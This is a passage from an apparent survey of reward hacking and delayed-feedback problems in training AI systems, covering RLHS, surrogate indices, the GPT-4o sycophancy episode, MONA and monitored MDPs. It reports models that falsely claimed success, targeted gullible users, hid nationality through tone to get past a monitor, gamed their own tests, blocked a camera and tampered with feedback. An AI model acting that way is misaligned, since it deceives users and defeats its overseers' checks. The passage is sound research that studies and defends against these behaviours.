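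Li and colleagues' method trains the monitor alongside the agent. The monitor reads the full record of what the agent did and accuses the agent of a specific deception, citing evidence. A separate verifier checks the accusation, and the agent loses reward if the verifier confirms it. Li and colleagues prove that every equilibrium between agent and monitor is honest if at least one of the truly best policies is honest, the verifier is always right, and the expected penalty exceeds what the agent gains from the rater's limited view. The result also holds with limited verifier error if the penalty is large enough.

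In the search task, this method reduced forbidden tool use to about zero in all three models. The trained models answered between 38% and 47% of questions correctly without the tool, compared with 16% to 33% before any training. A monitor with only 3 billion parameters worked about as well on the largest model. The method depended heavily on a reliable verifier. When Li and colleagues removed a simple check that the cited evidence appears in the record, the verifier approved about half of the unfounded accusations, and the agent kept using the tool almost every time.

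This method avoids having to model what raters believe, but it depends on a record that includes the forbidden act. If the record omits the act, the monitor has no evidence to cite and the agent is not penalised.

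## Feedback given before the outcome is known

A complete record of what an agent did does not include consequences that have not happened yet. A customer who rates a repair as soon as it is finished may have watched the whole job, but a quick fix may not fail until weeks later. The rating therefore reflects how long the customer expects the repair to last, and the agent can change that expectation by what it says.

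In the repair example, if the agent admits that 30% of quick fixes fail, the customer prefers the careful fix. If the agent promises that a quick fix will last and the customer believes it, the customer rates the quick fix 1 and the careful fix 0.6. Training on these ratings therefore favours a quick fix with a false promise. The raters in the previous section also had to guess, but the analysis assumed that the agent's behaviour did not affect their beliefs.

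To correct for feedback given too early, designers can show raters the outcome, or a simulation of it, before they rate. They can also keep the early signals but use them to predict the outcome instead of treating them as the reward.

### Hindsight simulation

Waiting for real outcomes takes time, and bad advice hurts people in the meantime. *RLHS*, by Liang, Hu and colleagues, proposes simulating the outcomes instead. A language model, used as a "world model", simulates what the user would probably do after the conversation and what would follow, and the rater sees this before giving a rating.

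The argument compares two ways of valuing a conversation. Let z be the user's state of mind at the end, including everything the assistant led them to believe, and let s be the actual state of the world, such as whether a television has the resolution the user wants. EU(s, z) is the user's expected utility if the world is in state s and the user acts on z. Then

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

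hindsight value = Σ P(s) × EU(s, z),

where both sums run over the possible states, b is the user's belief and P is the world model's. A rating at the end of the conversation measures the foresight value, which the assistant can raise by changing b without making anyone better off. In the hindsight value, the conversation still affects what the user does, but not how the simulated world responds.

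For example, suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on sale has it. Buying nothing is worth 0, buying an unsuitable set is worth −1, and buying a suitable one is worth up to 1. If the assistant honestly says that none will do, the customer leaves and the utility is 0. If the assistant claims that one set has 8K and the customer is 90% convinced, the customer buys it and the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the world model gives that set only a 10% chance of having 8K, the hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

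The world model doesn't have to be perfect. If it assigns probability e to the set having 8K, the false claim earns 2e − 1, which is less than honesty earns whenever e is below one half. The assistant can't raise e by being more persuasive, as long as the designers keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

An independent world model's errors can still do harm. If the model wrongly put e at 0.8, training would reward the false claim. A repair simulator that never produced late failures would give every quick fix a 1. The rater also sees the conversation, not just the outcome, so a charming assistant may still sway the rating somewhat.

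#### How far ahead the rater must see

Liang and colleagues prove a theorem about a different source of error, which is that the rater sees only N steps of what follows. Suppose rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the discount factor γ is below 1, and the rater compares two outcomes using the choice rule from the previous section, where β measures consistency. If ΔR is the difference between the two returns, the probability that the rater prefers the first outcome lies between

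σ(β(ΔR − ε)) and σ(β(ΔR + ε)), where ε = γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ).

The error ε is the most that discounted rewards after step N could change the comparison, as in the earlier bound for time limits. It shrinks to zero as N grows, so the rater's choices approach those of someone who saw everything. In the repair example, rewards range from −4 to 1. With γ at 0.99, ε is about 0.02 if the rater sees 1,000 steps and about 426 if the rater sees 15, which is too large to give any guarantee when a failure occurs at step 20.

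The theorem assumes that the outcomes shown are correct. The claim that a flawed world model also removes the incentive to mislead depends on the independence argument, which the paper makes informally.

#### Training runs

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the chatbot knew the price and eight features of three options, and the customer had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and chose which of two chatbots had given better service. Training used 10,000 of these comparisons for each task.

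Ordinary training used comparisons made right after the conversation. In "partial hindsight", the simulated customer learned something about the outcome, such as whether the purchase met the requirement, before making the comparison. Satisfaction and true utility both ranged from −1 to 1.

With PPO, a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model trained on immediate feedback reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 but a true utility of −0.71. Training with partial hindsight gave 0.41 and 0.18, which narrowed the gap from 1.68 to 0.23. Direct preference optimization produced a similar pattern, but the gap under immediate feedback was smaller, with true utility at −0.51. Llama-3-8B also became less useful under immediate feedback in the restaurant and course tasks, and hindsight substantially improved it.

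The small Llama-2 model could even serve as its own world model. Its simulations were less accurate, but PPO training with them still produced a true utility of 0.12. This supports the claim that the method tolerates some error, at least on a task where the outcome depends mostly on whether a product has a feature.

#### The study with 200 people

The training used simulated customers, so Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. Each participant received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the two models, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then keep or return the item. The regret rate is the share who regretted their purchase.

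| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots received almost the same first ratings, and a company that collected only those would have had a slight reason to choose the one that most buyers came to regret. People's first ratings correlated with their true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot, but not significantly for the one trained on immediate ratings. Immediate ratings are therefore most misleading for a model trained on them.

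The participants shopped to meet requirements the researchers had given them, risked none of their own money, and learned the result within minutes. In a small separate check, the simulated customer's preferences matched the majority of 30 human raters in all ten scenarios tested, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time.

Partial hindsight can also leave out important information, much as censored feedback does. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it, found that it had adjustable racks, and had no reason to complain. The customer would have discovered the overpayment only if the hindsight had also covered the alternatives. For advice with long-term, complicated consequences, a simulator would have to get much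 more right than a product's features.

### Predicting late outcomes from early signals

Economists and medical researchers have long used early measurements, called surrogates, to stand in for late outcomes. A cancer trial may measure tumour size because survival takes years to observe. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several surrogates into one prediction and states when the result is correct.

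The method needs two sets of data. The first comes from an experiment and records who received a treatment and everyone's early signals S, but not the late outcome Y. The second consists of historical records that contain S and Y but need not show who was treated. The historical records give the surrogate index, μ(S), the average late outcome among people with early signals S. The estimated treatment effect is the average of μ(S) among treated people in the experiment minus its average among untreated people. The full version also adjusts for characteristics measured before treatment.

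This equals the true average effect under three conditions:

- Unconfoundedness: the choice of who gets the treatment is as good as random, given what the records show.
- Surrogacy: among people with the same early signals, the treatment tells us nothing more about the late outcome.
- Comparability: the same early signals predict the same late outcomes in the experiment as in the historical records.

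Suppose that, in the repair service's records, 60% of machines that run hot the day after a repair later fail, and none that run cool do. Half of all quick fixes leave the machine hot, and no careful fix does. After one day instead of 90, the service can then estimate the later penalty for a quick fix at 0.5 × 0.6 × 4 = 1.2 and its total value at −0.2.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of employment data. The programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points over the nine years, but by 11.7 points over the first six quarters, so judging it by early employment would have nearly doubled its apparent benefit. A surrogate index built from six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare data estimated the nine-year effect at 6.1 points. An index built from only one quarter estimated it at 1.1 points, so the early signals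 have to cover enough of what the programme changes.

#### Podcasts at Spotify

Spotify uses early signals to recommend podcasts. It aims to help people form lasting habits, which it measures by how many days they listen to a show in the 60 days after discovering it. The system has no complete data on a new show until those 60 days have passed. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns from the days observed so far.

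The system uses data from past shows to estimate how listening on each day relates to listening on later days. If an extra day of listening in the first ten days usually goes with two more in the next fifty, the system can raise a new show's 60-day forecast by three days when its early listeners average one day above normal. It adjusts the forecast less when few people have tried the show, and revises it every day. The bandit version then uses Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each show from the current forecasts and recommends the show with the highest draw.

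In simulations with real listening data from 200 shows, a learner whose only reward was listeners coming back on the second day kept making poor choices. One that waited for the full reward did no better until day 60. The method with daily forecasts performed almost as well as a hypothetical learner that saw all 60 days at once. Its advantage came mostly from the historical data, since without that data at the start it did about as badly as the waiting learner.

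Spotify also ran a two-month live test in which it ranked shows using the daily forecasts but did not deliberately explore. For recently released shows, the number of days people listened over 60 days, per recommendation shown, rose by more than 50%. Across all shows it rose by 7%, while the number of new shows people tried per recommendation fell slightly. Spotify then adopted the method for hundreds of millions of listeners.

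The early signals here are part of the reward, since listening on day three counts towards the 60-day total. The complete totals eventually arrive and can correct a bad forecast. Neither the early signals nor the totals help with a harm that doesn't show up in listening data, and 60 days of listening is still a proxy for whether the podcast was worth the time.

#### How optimisation breaks the prediction

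A surrogate can predict well for years and then fail once a system is optimized to raise it. Suppose the repair agent's reward depends on the next day's temperature, and the agent learns to attach a fan. Every machine now runs cool, so the index predicts no failures and gives the quick fix a value of 1. The machines still fail 30% of the time, because the fan removes the heat caused by a bad repair without improving the repair. Surrogacy no longer holds, since two cool machines now have different chances of failing depending on which fix they received.

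Athey and colleagues work out how large such an error can be. Let ρ be the share of cases that get the treatment, ρ(S) the share among cases with early signals S, and c the largest effect the treatment can have on the late outcome when S is held fixed. If the other two conditions hold, the estimate is wrong by at most

c × (average of ρ(S)(1 − ρ(S))) / (ρ(1 − ρ)).

The fraction is 0 if the early signals identify exactly who was treated and 1 if they carry no information about treatment. In the fan example, every machine gives the same reading, so the fraction is 1 and the index misses the entire expected cost of 1.2. The formula is of little use without a limit on c. We also can't test whether surrogacy holds using data that never record the treatment and the late outcome together.

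Athey and colleagues give the example of advertising. People who click on an informative advertisement are more likely to buy, but clickbait raises clicks without raising interest. Adding a second signal, such as time spent on the website, makes the index harder to game, though an optimiser might find a way to raise that signal too.

Surrogates can also mislead without any gaming. People with more free time may use a service more now and later, which makes the effect of early use on later use look larger in the service's records than it is. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that, with this kind of confounding, a change could raise early engagement and lower retention. That paper and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) offer corrections for hidden common causes, under different assumptions.

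Companies that run many experiments rarely see such reversals. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) collected the experience of 15 online platforms in *Evaluating for the Long Term*. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But reversals cluster in experiments that change content quality. When Facebook removed ranking rules against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month and lower after two years.

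The reassuring figure comes from changes that product teams thought worth testing, whereas a reinforcement learner searches for whatever raises the surrogate most. Sigerson and colleagues report an example from one participant. If activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, a team can raise day-7 activity by sending a notification every seven days, which breaks the relationship between the two. The paper concludes that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. For a learner, that would mean repeatedly checking the surrogate against late outcomes from its current policy, because outcomes from an older policy may no longer apply.

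### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and does not say how much each change contributed.

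OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user data were positive. Those data included thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that the training had rewarded, so they were a poor check on that training.

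The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to change the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, said that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the company would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let testers' judgement block a release even when user data looked good, and to try some models with volunteers first. Its two posts report no results from these commitments.

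Long-term satisfaction would correct for advice that users come to regret. It would do less about flattery that they go on enjoying. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse that problem without any delay. They show that the initial direction of change depends on the covariance between agreeing with the user and the learned reward. If the model agrees in a share p of its responses, this covariance is

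p(1 − p) × (average reward when it agrees − average reward when it doesn't).

Optimisation starts to increase agreement whenever agreeing responses receive higher rewards on average, even if each rater only mildly prefers them. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents this increase, but applying it requires a way to recognise agreement.

The timing of ratings can also introduce errors. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users of a deployed chatbot rarely gave a thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but did react to the final answer, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up ratings favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up while saying thanks and goodbye at the end of a conversation, which taught the predictor to reward flattery. This is the credit assignment problem again, since the rating arrives after the turn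 that deserved it. The developers stopped using these predictors as a direct reward and kept them as one of several scores for ranking candidate responses.

### Learning which users to exploit

Several months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In one task, it tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. Admitting the failure usually earned a bad rating, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another task, it learned to encourage simulated therapy clients to act on harmful desires, such as using drugs.

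Most real people would not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy task with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

This is hard to notice because it changes the average reward very little. Suppose 2% of users give 1 for encouragement and −1 for honest advice, and everyone else does the reverse. Giving everyone honest advice earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. Encouraging only the 2% raises the average to 1. A model that can tell the groups apart can gain this 0.04 without losing any reward from the other users.

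Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change, and when 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model's scores matched those of the original model. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some tasks. In the booking task, the trained model stopped falsely claiming success but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether the weather was good enough for the trip.

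Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, partly for ethical reasons. The users' descriptions contained strong hints about who was gullible, although the researchers report that the result did not depend on describing users as gullible. They also point out that paid raters are less exposed to targeting, because a model is usually given no information about the person who will rate it.

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reported similar targeting in empathetic chatbots, using a different training setup in which the model could see users' traits. It contrasts this with the more usual case, where the model cannot see which users are looking for validation. In theory, training then optimises an average over all kinds of user. In the example above, that would protect the 2%, since encouraging everyone would earn −0.96. But if 60% of users rewarded encouragement, giving it to everyone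 would earn 0.2 and giving honest advice would earn −0.2, so even the 40% who wanted honest advice would lose it.

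## Training on one step at a time with a judge who looks ahead

In the repair example, a time limit of 15 steps hid every failure at step 20, so the agent learned to prefer the quick fix. Some researchers shorten the horizon on purpose, because an agent that never learns from later rewards has no incentive to scheme to get them.

For example, suppose each machine has an alarm that reports failures, and the agent loses 4 only when an alarm goes off. After a repair, the agent can disconnect the alarm, but the time this takes reduces its reward by 0.05. Without discounting, a quick fix followed by a disconnection earns 0.95, a careful fix earns 0.6, and a quick fix with a working alarm averages −0.2. Training on the whole return therefore favours disconnecting the alarm. But 30% of the machines still fail, so the true reward averages −0.25.

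Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking, meaning that the high return requires at least two of the steps. Disconnecting the alarm after a careful fix only wastes 0.05, and a quick fix with a working alarm loses money. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), trains the agent on one step at a time and relies on a judge to look ahead.

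### The ordinary and the myopic objective

Let rᵢ be the reward at step i. Ordinary training looks for the action that maximises the expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

Myopic training keeps only rᵢ, which is the same as setting γ to 0. MONA maximises

rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is the judge's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. In practice, the training software cuts each episode into one-step episodes and adds the approval to each step's reward.

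Under MONA, disconnecting the alarm earns an immediate reward of −0.05 and no positive reward until later, so the agent doesn't learn to do it unless the judge approves. The judge doesn't have to recognise the scheme, as long as disconnecting the alarm doesn't look useful. But the judge does have to foresee failures, because the agent would choose the quick fix if there were no approval score. Giving quick fixes an approval score of −1.2 prevents this.

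The approval also has to be a forecast, not a calculation from what happened next. If the service based it on later alarms, disconnecting an alarm after a quick fix would avoid an expected penalty of 1.2 and earn that much approval, so even one-step training would reward the scheme.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove a theorem about these incentives. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if its action affects the variable and the variable affects its objective. In ordinary training, these variables include all later states and rewards. In MONA, they include only the current step's resulting state, reward and approval, provided the approval doesn't depend on later outcomes. Because approval is among them, the agent still has an incentive to mislead the judge. The theorem covers only what training rewards, and a trained network may pursue a scheme for other reasons.

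Maximising reward plus approval at each step still produces the best long-term policy if the approval equals the expected future return under that policy. If the judge instead forecasts the return under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Both results apply to whichever reward the judge forecasts, so a judge who forecast alarms instead of failures could approve of disconnecting the alarms.

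### Three experiments

#### Writing tests and code

Farquhar and colleagues first trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on 649 short programming problems. For each problem, the model wrote ten tests and then a program. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was mainly the share of the model's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for length.

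Both training methods used the same rewards, but ordinary training also reinforced the writing of tests with the reward the program later earned. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but did much better on separate, high-quality tests. This pattern held across ten random seeds per method.

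The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They warn that this probably affected which strategies it explored.

#### Loan decisions

In the second experiment, the same model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

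The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the ordinary agent scored well above that. Neither agent triggered the monitor much. When the researchers swapped only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agent's reward fell sharply but the MONA agent's didn't.

The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one application, a teacher earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year. The summary described a very low debt-to-income ratio when the applicant was Welsh, but warned that the margin was extremely low when the applicant was English.

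The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have caused this, because the agent still hid the information in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. *Do models say what they learn?* reports a similar result for a 7-billion-parameter model, which learned to decide loans by attributes such as nationality but rarely mentioned them in its reasoning.

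The researchers also tested approval based on outcomes. They had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary, and used the reward for that decision as approval. Although training was still myopic, the agent learned to sway the frozen model through tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. Farquhar and colleagues see this as a warning about hindsight feedback.

#### Blocking a camera

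The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The designers wanted the agent to push one box into the hole. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed in and lost 0.01 for each step. The episode ended after 50 steps or when a camera detected a box going in. The agent could get more reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in, because the second box added 1 and even 50 extra steps would have subtracted only 0.5.

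*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final rates for neural networks trained with PPO. The ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never hacked it and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath took these figures from the original researchers' released data, so they are not an independent replication.

Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon and the quality of the approval. Longer horizons made hacking more common. Noisier approval made the one-step agent worse at the task, but even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without hacking at some intermediate horizon. Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task.

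Another test started with a policy that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed this behaviour in about as many steps as learning the task from scratch, so MONA can also help when the agent has already learned the hack.

### Performance costs and remaining hacks

A MONA agent generally earns less observed reward than an ordinary one, because it does not learn good strategies that the judge fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues' example of such a strategy is Move 37 in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, a brilliant move that top players first took for a blunder. In 2025 they advised against using MONA for then-current systems and recommended better monitoring first. They intend the method for more capable systems whose reward hacking people may be unable to detect.

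MONA also does not prevent hacks within a single step. In the coding task, an agent could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A chatbot can flatter the user in a single response. If the judge wrongly approves of such an action, training reinforces it.

MONA's effect therefore depends on how a step is defined. If the repair agent chose a whole plan for each job as one action, "quick fix, then disconnect the alarm" would be a single step, and MONA would not remove the incentive to choose it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the judge can evaluate accurately. An agent might also unintentionally take the first step of a scheme because that step looks good for other reasons.

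### Decoupled approval

A single action can also corrupt the judge's score, for example by changing the number on a display. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by having the agent draw two actions independently from its policy at each step. The agent carries out one, a, and asks the judge about the other, k. The update changes only the probability of k.

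Suppose honest work deserves an approval score of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent sees. If the agent is scored on the action it takes, work gets 1 and tampering gets 10. Under decoupled approval, the agent is scored on an action chosen independently of the one it takes. If it tampers on a fraction x of steps, the average score is 1 + 10x for work and 10x for tampering, so work always averages 1 more.

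The general proof is short. Let δ(k) be the judge's true approval of k, and let c be the amount that the executed action adds to the score. The average update is the average of

(δ(k) + c) × ∇log π(k).

The agent draws k independently of a, so c is independent of k. This means c drops out of the average, like a baseline, and the expected update is the same as it would be without tampering.

This requires the tampering to add the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. Suppose it adds 10 only to questions about tampering. Those questions then get an average reward of 10x while questions about work get a reward of 1, so training favours tampering once x exceeds 10%. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings, but suspect that weaker guarantees hold if such actions are rare enough. The judge's approval must also be accurate, which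 may be harder for an action the agent never carries out.

They tested the method in a simulated 3D room where an agent collected apples. The room stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could move. The judge was a network trained on the true rewards, and it gave no special penalty for tampering.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
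|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary training with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| One-step approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Training on rewards the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

One-step approval prevented most of the tampering because the agent no longer went looking for the blocks, though it still moved them when it came across them while collecting apples. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent with nothing to gain from it. A version based on Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, improved less, from 26% to 12%.

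Relying on a penalty alone is risky because an agent can learn to evade the detector. The detector fired in 98% of episodes from an ordinary agent that had not trained against it. The agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

### Hidden harms and blocked schemes

A short horizon removes legitimate long-term penalties along with the long-term rewards for scheming. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) analyses this conflict for systems that can influence what people want. A shorter horizon can make some kinds of influence impossible and others not worth the effort, but it can also hide the long-term harms of influence. For example, clickbait raises engagement now and lowers users' trust later, so a one-step recommender chooses it, while one with a longer horizon may not. The paper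 concludes that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive for influence.

The repair agent with an alarm has the same problem. If the horizon is too short to reach step 20, the agent never learns about failures, but if it is longer, the agent learns that disconnecting the alarm avoids the penalty. No horizon prevents both outcomes, because the benefit of disconnecting the alarm comes at the same step as the penalty would.

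A judge can solve this by subtracting four times the expected failure rate from the reward for a quick fix. In the following table, the judge neither rewards nor penalises disconnecting the alarm.

| Training | What the agent learns | Training reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole return | quick fix, alarm disconnected | 0.95 | −0.25 |
| One step, no judge | quick fix, alarm left on | 1.00 | −0.20 |
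| One step, judge expects 5% to fail | quick fix, alarm left on | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| One step, judge expects 30% to fail | careful fix, alarm left on | 0.60 | 0.60 |

One-step training prevents the disconnection in every case. But the agent chooses the careful fix only if the judge expects more than 10% of quick fixes to fail, as with the rater who could not see later failures. If nobody suspects that quick fixes fail, MONA trains the agent to use them no matter how many alarms go off.

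If the agent could not disconnect the alarm, training on the whole return would teach it to use the careful fix, and no judge would be needed. MONA is therefore more useful when the agent can corrupt the measurement of outcomes and the judge can predict those outcomes reasonably well. Ordinary training is better when the measurements are secure and the harms are hard to foresee.

An intermediate horizon can work if the hack takes longer than the intended task. Farquhar and colleagues changed Camera Dropbox so that the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without causing hacking. But designers don't know how many steps an undiscovered hack would take. A longer horizon can also reduce reward. In a small example from the paper, a one-step agent earns 91 and a two-step agent earns −91.

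*Stop Summation* (2025) limits the influence of later rewards in a different way. It trains language models using a score for each step of their reasoning. When each step was credited with the sum of its own score and all later ones, a model learned to write high-scoring "thinking" steps without solving the problem. The paper instead credits each step with the lowest of those scores. If the scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the first step gets 0.2 instead of 1.9, and adding more high-scoring steps no longer helps. A later mistake still lowers the credit for earlier steps, so this is not myopic training.

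#### Learned judges

In Camera Dropbox, the judge's forecasts came from a policy that already solved the task as intended. Heath replaced this judge with two simple classifiers, which estimated the probabilities of intended behaviour and hacking, and used the difference between these probabilities as the approval. In the best run, the agent did not hack, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

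This doesn't establish that learned approval is safe. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. An agent that rarely manages to push a box into the hole may also be unable to carry out the hack. Longer training could improve its performance or cause the hacking to return.

The repair service could base its judge's forecasts on failure records from human technicians, which the agent cannot affect. If it instead updated the forecasts using the agent's alarms, disconnected alarms would gradually lower the expected failure rate and make quick fixes look better. One-step training would still not reward the agent for disconnecting alarms, because the benefit would come in later jobs.

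#### When later rewards leak back in

Other parts of the training process can restore that incentive. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past choices. Defecting earns more in the current round, but cooperating increases the reward available in the next. Agents trained with γ at 0 should always defect, but some learned to cooperate.

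This happened with some Q-learning agents and with population-based training, which trains several agents at once and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Each agent's updates may use only immediate rewards, but selection between agents favours those whose earlier actions led to higher rewards later. If the repair service trained several agents and kept those with the fewest alarms, it could also select for agents that disconnect the alarms.

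Krueger and colleagues tried moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that no agent stayed to benefit from its earlier actions. This removed the incentive in their simple tests but did not work well in a simulated content recommender.

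## Learning safely when some rewards can never be seen

When the repair agent disconnected an alarm, ordinary training treated the unreported failures as if they carried no penalty. Designers can instead define the agent's goal to include every reward, even those it never sees. The agent then has to estimate the unseen rewards or make an assumption about them.

### Monitored decision processes

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a problem with changing states, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In 2024 Parisi, Mohammedalamen and others extended it to the monitored Markov decision process, which links two processes, the environment and the monitor. The environment has states and actions, and it produces a reward after every action. The monitor determines whether the agent sees that reward. The monitor has states and actions too, so the agent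 may be able to influence whether it sees the reward, for example by pressing a button or asking a supervisor. Monitoring can also carry a penalty, which the agent always sees.

The agent's goal is to maximise the discounted sum of all rewards, seen or unseen. For example, if a supervisor goes home for the night, the agent stops receiving feedback but its task stays the same.

In the alarm example, the alarm is the monitor. A failure counts against the agent whether or not the alarm reports it. An agent that learned the penalty for failures while the alarms worked can use the same estimate when they are off. It then loses 0.05 by disconnecting an alarm and gains nothing.

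This requires a truthful monitor, which either shows the true reward or marks it as missing. If the software records a disconnected alarm's silence as a reward of 0, the monitor is not truthful and the agent learns the wrong value.

In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) call a problem solvable if only one reward function fits everything the agent could ever observe. If the agent can never see some reward, many reward functions fit and the problem is unsolvable. In their example, an agent can go right to a snake, up to some gold, or left to a place whose reward it never sees. That place might hold another snake or a treasure worth more than the gold.

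For unsolvable problems, they aim for the minimax-optimal policy, which is the policy that would be best if every reward the agent can never see had its lowest possible value. In the example, the agent goes up and takes the gold. In a solvable problem, the minimax-optimal policy is the best policy.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) uses a slightly looser definition, under which a problem is still solvable if one policy is best whatever the unseen rewards are. It calls a problem hopeless if every policy is best under some reward function that fits the observations, as when no reward is ever visible. This condition is stronger than the one for the hopeless class in partial monitoring.

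### Monitored MBIE-EB

Learning a minimax-optimal policy is difficult because optimism and pessimism can both fail. Parisi and colleagues illustrate the problem with optimism using a corridor that has a small coin nearby, a large coin further away, and a button that makes the coins' rewards visible but carries a penalty. An optimistic agent expects the same high reward from both coins, so it takes the nearer one without pressing the button. It never sees what the coin was worth, so its estimate never falls and it keeps taking the small coin. A pessimistic agent may avoid every action whose reward it hasn't seen, including those whose rewards it could have seen with more effort.

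Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, extends an earlier method called model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus. It keeps a model of the average rewards and of how often each action leads to each state. Before each episode, it adjusts the rewards in the model, calculates the best plan for the adjusted model, and follows it throughout the episode. It adjusts the rewards differently in two kinds of episode.

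In an "optimize" episode, the agent pursues the task. If it has seen the reward for an action in a given environment state n times, the model uses

(average seen reward) + β/√n,

where β sets the size of the bonus. The bonus encourages the agent to try actions it is still uncertain about. Similar bonuses cover uncertainty about the price of monitoring and about which state comes next. If n is 0, the model uses the lowest possible environment reward instead.

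In an "observe" episode, the agent ignores the task and looks for rewards it has never seen. The model rewards each attempt by an upper confidence bound on the chance that the missing reward will appear. After m failed attempts, this bound is

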